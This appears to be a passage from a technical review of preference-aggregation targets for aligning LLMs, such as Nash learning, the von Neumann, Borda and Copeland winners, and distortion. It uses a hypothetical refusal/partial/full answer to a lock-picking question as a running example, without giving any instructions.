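Almost all these results are win rates judged by LLMs, and most are against a single baseline. If the judge's preferences are cyclic, such a win rate can favour a policy that exploits the baseline over the von Neumann winner, which is the policy Nash learning aims for. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and the baseline always writes A. A policy that always writes C scores 60%, while the von Neumann winner scores 50%, even though it is the only policy that no response can beat more than half the time.

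Transitive preferences can cause a milder version of this problem. Nash-MD had a slightly lower win rate than RLHF against the starting model (98.2% versus 99.0%) but beat RLHF in a direct comparison. When every policy beats the starting model almost every time, win rates against that model are little help in identifying the best policy.

Huang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against a human annotator, who agreed with it on 88% of 500 pairs of responses. They also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini judge three of the trained policies, and all three judges ranked the policies in the same order. One policy's score ranged from 36.1% to 46.1% depending on the judge, while HRC with changing weights led Bradley-Terry by 0.9 to 3.1 points. Neither check can reveal cycles among the trained policies, because the judges compared each policy with the benchmark's baseline and not with the other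 policies.

The length correction also affects the results. With the Gemma-2B preference model, changing HRC's weights raised the length-controlled win rate from 43.0% to 44.8%, but the uncorrected rate hardly changed (47.0% and 46.9%). The policy wrote slightly shorter responses, and the correction for length accounts for the whole gain.

A better measure for the Nash target is the highest win rate that any opponent achieves against the policy. Among the 14 policies in the summarisation experiment, that figure was 47.0% for the best Nash-MD policy, 59.2% for self-play and 59.8% for RLHF. None of the opponents had been trained to beat the Nash-MD policy, so a stronger opponent might still win more often against it.

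## Which target suits overseers who are inconsistent?

The best target depends on why the overseers' judgments are intransitive. If each overseer is consistent but they disagree with one another, the von Neumann winner has the strongest formal case, although it can make a model's answers random and let a bare majority decide everything. If a single overseer switches between criteria, the developer should collect judgments on each criterion separately. If the overseers miss flaws in the responses, their mistakes affect every target, and only better judging helps.

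### A refusal, a partial answer and a full answer

Suppose a user asks an LLM how burglars open a common type of door lock. The LLM can refuse, describe the lock's weakness without the steps (a partial answer), or give full instructions. Three groups of overseers each have a consistent ranking:

- 40% put safety first: refusal, partial answer, full answer.
- 35% dislike refusals but want some caution: partial answer, full answer, refusal.
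- 25% think that a half-answer misleads homeowners: full answer, refusal, partial answer.

Together they prefer the refusal to the partial answer 65% of the time, the partial answer to the full answer 75% of the time, and the full answer to the refusal 60% of the time.

| Target | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | No response qualifies |
| Copeland winner | All three tie, with one win each |
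| Borda winner | Always give the partial answer, which averages 55% (refusal 52.5%, full answer 42.5%) |
| von Neumann winner | Refuse 50% of the time, answer fully 30%, answer partially 20% |

The last row follows from a formula in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025). With three groups in this pattern, each response's weight is one minus twice the share of overseers who rank it second.

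A reward model trained on evenly sampled pairs would also rank the partial answer first. But Pásztor and colleagues point out that leaving out one pair of a cycle can put any of the three responses first. For example, without comparisons of the partial and full answers, the reward model ranks the full answer first. The choice of pairs alone can therefore determine whether the LLM gives out the instructions.

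### The axioms behind the von Neumann winner

The formal case for the von Neumann winner is that it alone satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* argues that both properties are desirable in practice because they stop an organiser from changing the result by splitting up the voters or adding variants of an option.

The lock example shows how the Copeland winner fails the first axiom. Suppose a second, equally large pool of overseers has a cycle in the opposite direction, with two-thirds of them holding each preference. All three responses have the same Copeland score within each pool, so the refusal is a Copeland winner in both. But when the developer combines the pools, the partial answer beats the refusal 50.8% of the time and the full answer 54.2% of the time, so it becomes the only Copeland winner. This can't happen with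 the von Neumann winner, because if a mix wins at least half its comparisons in each pool, its combined win rate is an average of rates that are all at least one half.

The Borda winner passes this test but fails the second axiom, because adding a second refusal that the overseers treat exactly like the first would change the winner from the partial answer to a refusal.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* also notes that the von Neumann winner satisfies both axioms even if individual voters have circular or incomplete preferences. This is useful when overseers are inconsistent.

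However, the axioms do little to ensure a good result. Brandl and Brandt point out that a rule could reverse everyone's preferences, compute the von Neumann winner, and still satisfy both axioms, so they need a separate condition to exclude it. Their uniqueness proof also assumes an unlimited supply of possible responses, which is reasonable for text. Neither axiom accounts for how much anyone cares about the outcome.

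Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue more directly that an LLM's developer has in effect chosen a voting rule, because the trained model turns annotators' comparisons into a probability distribution over responses. They argue that the rule should follow a majority when there is one and reflect disagreement when there isn't. They also object to the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because it pulls the result towards a policy that only predicts text and isn't guaranteed to be aligned. Nash learning usually has the same penalty, so this objection applies to it too.

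### Random answers

Pásztor and colleagues object to random behaviour where people need consistent, reliable answers. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* defends lotteries for frequent, low-stakes choices, such as where a group of colleagues has lunch, but accepts that lotteries would be highly controversial in a US presidential election.

Random refusals protect less when the user can ask again. If the LLM gives the full answer 30% of the time, a user who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting it at least once, and one who asks ten times has a 97% chance. Refusing half the time therefore gives very little protection. The developer could instead draw one response at random and use it every time, but this carries a 30% chance of releasing a model that always gives the full answer.

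Pásztor and colleagues avoid randomness by having the two players move in turn. A *leader* gives a response, then a *follower* sees it and tries to beat it. The leader gains nothing by randomising, because the follower reacts to the response itself. The leader should therefore choose the response whose worst defeat is smallest. In the lock example, that is the refusal, which loses to the full answer 60–40. The partial answer loses to the refusal 65–35, and the full answer loses to the partial answer 75–25.

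The follower is meant for users who reject an answer and want another. If the three groups of users are equally large, three draws from the von Neumann winner include a given user's favourite response 70% of the time. The leader's response and two successive follower responses always include it, because the follower moves around the cycle. This helps with summaries or stories. But for the lock question, the follower's reply to a refusal is the full answer, so a user who asked twice would always get the instructions, and the developer would have to use the leader alone.

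In tests on a small LLM, the leader roughly tied with a policy trained by Nash-MD, and the follower beat the leader in 60.5% of comparisons. With a larger LLM, the follower scored higher than the leader on AlpacaEval (44.6% versus 35.0%) but was less accurate on instructions that a program can check (61.9% versus 71.7%).

### How much people care

Suppose the safety-first group thinks publishing the instructions would be a disaster, while everyone else only mildly prefers the full answer to a refusal. If the win rates stay the same, the von Neumann winner still gives the instructions 30% of the time. The Copeland and Borda winners don't change either, because all three depend only on win rates.

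Win rates can contain some information about strength, however. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user gives every response a value u between 0 and 1. The user then prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−b × (u(x) − u(y)))),

where b determines how reliably users follow their own values. People who care little about a difference answer almost at random, so their votes largely cancel out. People who care a lot nearly always vote the same way.

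Suppose b = 5 and there are only two options, the refusal and the full answer. A minority values the refusal at 1 and the full answer at 0, so its members vote for the refusal 99.3% of the time. Everyone else values the full answer at 0.2 and the refusal at 0, and votes for the full answer 73% of the time. The refusal then wins the vote if the minority makes up more than about 32% of users. If everyone always voted for their preferred response, the minority would need more than 50%. But the refusal has the higher average value whenever the minority exceeds about 17%, so between 17% and 32% the full answer wins the vote despite its lower average value.

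Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by *distortion*, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the trained policy, in the worst case. For Nash learning it is

(b / 2) × (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b)).

With b = 5, the distortion is about 2.5, so Nash learning guarantees at least 39% of the best achievable average value. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee more. The worst case occurs when a few people care a lot and many care a little.

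The guarantee for Nash learning holds no matter how the developer samples the pairs or how close the policy must stay to the reference policy. The distortion of ordinary RLHF is at least about twice as high when b is large, and it can grow exponentially with b when the policy must stay close to the reference policy. If the developer doesn't choose the two responses in a pair independently, as is the case under many query rules, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed b.

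These results are a good reply to the objection only if people answer more randomly when they care less. A conscientious annotator who always votes for the better response, even when it is only slightly better, breaks this assumption. Gölz and colleagues note that without such randomness, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, even for rules that randomise. The averages also leave out anyone who doesn't vote, such as the people whose homes are burgled.

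### Bare majorities

If the developer removed the partial answer from the lock example, the von Neumann winner would always give the full answer, because 60% of overseers prefer it to a refusal. A majority of 50.1% would have the same effect. Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner.

One alternative is to weight each response by its share of first choices. With only the refusal and the full answer available, the LLM would refuse 40% of the time. On average, though, this would satisfy only 52% of the overseers (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% under majority rule. A developer who still wants proportional shares can't rely on adjusting the game's payoffs to get them. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no smooth function of the pairwise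 preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches such a target distribution.

Another option is to show the user several responses. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) points out that this doesn't help if the policy always gives the majority's favourite, because every response is then the same. Its method rewards variety by training the policy in a game with k + 1 players, where a player wins if the user prefers its response to all the others. In a three-player game, for example, two players might both give the response that 51% of users prefer. The third player then wins 49% of the time if it gives the minority's favourite, but only a third of the time if it gives the same response as the other two.

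When the user picks the best of k draws from the resulting policy, the chosen response wins at least k/(k + 1) of its comparisons with any single rival response. This is 67% for two draws and 90% for nine, and no method can guarantee a higher rate. The approach suits matters of taste. But it can't settle the question about locks, because a user who sees all three responses already has the instructions.

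### When the choice of target matters less

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning is too pessimistic, because it prepares the policy for the worst possible opponent. They propose a procedure that improves one response at a time:

1. Draw a response from the reference policy.
2. Draw a replacement, giving each candidate a probability proportional to how often the reference policy produces it, multiplied by the odds that the judge prefers it to the current response.
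3. Repeat the second step until the long-run shares settle.

If the reference policy is equally likely to give each response about locks, the shares settle at about 37% refusals, 35% partial answers and 28% full answers. This procedure therefore has the same problem with repeated requests as the von Neumann winner. It also lacks that winner's guarantee, because an LLM that always refused would beat this mix about 53% of the time.

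The methods nearly agree when preferences are almost transitive. Koriyama and Liang prove that, in this case, their procedure and Nash learning both stay close to RLHF with each response's average preference as the reward, and both make the same first correction for cycles. Preferences are "almost transitive" here if their cyclic part is small relative to the penalty for leaving the reference policy. With the penalty weight of 0.008 in Munos and colleagues' experiment, even a cyclic part of one percentage point would be too large.

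Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend ordinary reward models on different grounds. Developers usually collect at most one label per pair, so the recorded preference is 0% or 100%. If one response wins all its recorded comparisons, a reward model will rank it first, because raising its score always improves the fit. When there are several labels per pair, they suggest replacing them with the majority's choice. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the reward model then ranks responses by how many others each one beats, so the Copeland winner comes first instead of the Borda winner.

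The weakness of this defence is that the response that wins in the labels may not win among the overseers. If overseers prefer a response to each of nine others 60% of the time, it has only a 1% chance of winning all nine comparisons when each is labelled once. In the lock example, single labels from randomly drawn overseers would put the refusal first 26% of the time, the partial answer 26% and the full answer 15%. In the remaining 33% of cases, the labels would form a cycle and the scores would tie. Chance would still partly determine the LLM's policy, but only once, when the developer collected the labels. A reward model that pools labels across similar prompts may in effect average them, so that the Borda winner scores highest again.

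Shi and colleagues show that game-based methods still find a Condorcet winner if the estimated preferences have the right direction for every pair, even if the strengths are wrong. When there is no Condorcet winner, keeping all the weight inside the Smith set also requires the estimates for the two orders of a pair to add up to 100%. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including the one Munos and colleagues use, don't guarantee this. A developer can fix it by averaging the model's predictions over both orders.

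When one response beats all the others, majority-vote labels and Nash learning lead to the same response, provided the data show the right winner for each pair. The argument for Nash learning is stronger when preferences form a cycle, but the developer must then accept randomized answers.

### One judge with several criteria

A single LLM judge could also produce the percentages in the lock example by applying the first group's ranking 40% of the time, the second's 35% and the third's 25%. The preference matrix and every target would be the same, but the argument for the von Neumann winner would be much weaker because there would be no groups of people to treat fairly.

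*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports evidence of such mixtures. Seven open-weight LLMs compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. They judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each LLM received every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

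A single ranking with random errors could not explain the results, even when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The test detects soft intransitivity as well as full cycles.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, each with its own set of scores. The mixture often predicted new comparisons better than a single set of scores did. The effective number of rankings varied widely. In the car dilemmas it was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, compared with 2.6 for people.

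These rankings may reflect mistakes or rules of thumb rather than different values. Qwen 2.5 14B had an effective 4.5 rankings of half-lives, a question with one correct answer, so some of those rankings probably come from different mistakes or rules of thumb. The higher figures are also less certain, because the method became less accurate with five rankings in tests on artificial data. Different mixtures can also produce the same win rates. When the developer knows which criteria matter, asking the judge to apply one at a time is safer than inferring them from mixed answers.

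Asking about each criterion separately can also take fewer comparisons. In the lock example, the Hoeffding bound requires about 240 comparisons in total to learn which response wins each of the three pairs, with at most a 5% risk of error per pair. If the judge applies one criterion at a time and then gives the same answer 95% of the time, there are nine results to learn instead of three, but each needs only about eight comparisons, or 72 in all.

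Each criterion then has a Condorcet winner, which is also its Copeland and von Neumann winner. The refusal wins on the first, the partial answer on the second and the full answer on the third. The developer still has to combine the criteria, and a majority vote among them would recreate the cycle. Giving one criterion priority or adding up weighted scores avoids this. For instance, the developer could put safety first for questions about burglary and have the LLM refuse. Either way, the developer decides how much each criterion counts, and the result no longer depends on how often the judge happened to apply each one.

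### Flaws that overseers miss

Suppose the full answer includes a step that makes burglary much easier, but describes it in technical language that most overseers skim. If all the overseers had noticed the step, they would have preferred the full answer to the refusal 20% of the time instead of 60%, and to the partial answer 10% of the time instead of 25%. The refusal would then have won under all four targets. But the developer has only the original votes, so each target still gives the result in the table above.

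Xing describes such votes with a simple formula:

log-odds of the vote = default + attention × true difference.

The true difference is how much better one response is by the standard the overseer means to apply. Attention is how much of that difference the overseer notices. The default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format.

A vote near 50–50 can reflect either a small true difference or inattentive overseers, and we can't tell which from votes alone. Xing proves that any set of true values can explain any set of vote probabilities, given suitable defaults. Neither a larger reward model nor a preference model that reproduces a cycle perfectly would help, because both learn only what people voted for.

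The absence of cycles doesn't show that overseers are unbiased, because a fixed preference for familiar formats or longer responses produces none. Equally low attention to all pairs also produces no cycles, but it does less damage because it only makes every preference look weaker.

Hidden flaws are a particular problem for query rules that select pairs with uncertain results. When votes are evenly split, another vote is normally informative. But if attention is zero and there is no default, votes split evenly and contain no information about which response is better. Uncertainty sampling could then use much of the query budget on pairs that the overseers can't judge.

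Better judging can help much more than extra votes. Xing's lower bound implies that, when preferences are weak, the minimum number of votes is roughly inversely proportional to the square of overseers' attention. If overseers notice so little of a large difference that they vote 55–45, doubling their attention would change the split to about 60–40 and cut the minimum from about 80 votes to about 20. Even if each pair took twice as long to judge, the developer would need only half the total time.

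Xing suggests testing how much people's judgments improve with more time, better access to information and help from AI. Meanwhile, a developer can have experts examine, with no time limit, a sample of the pairs on which overseers split evenly. If the experts split evenly too, the responses are probably about equally good, and collecting more votes on them is a waste. If the experts mostly agree, the first overseers probably missed something, and the developer should have similar pairs judged again more carefully before using any rule to choose a winner.
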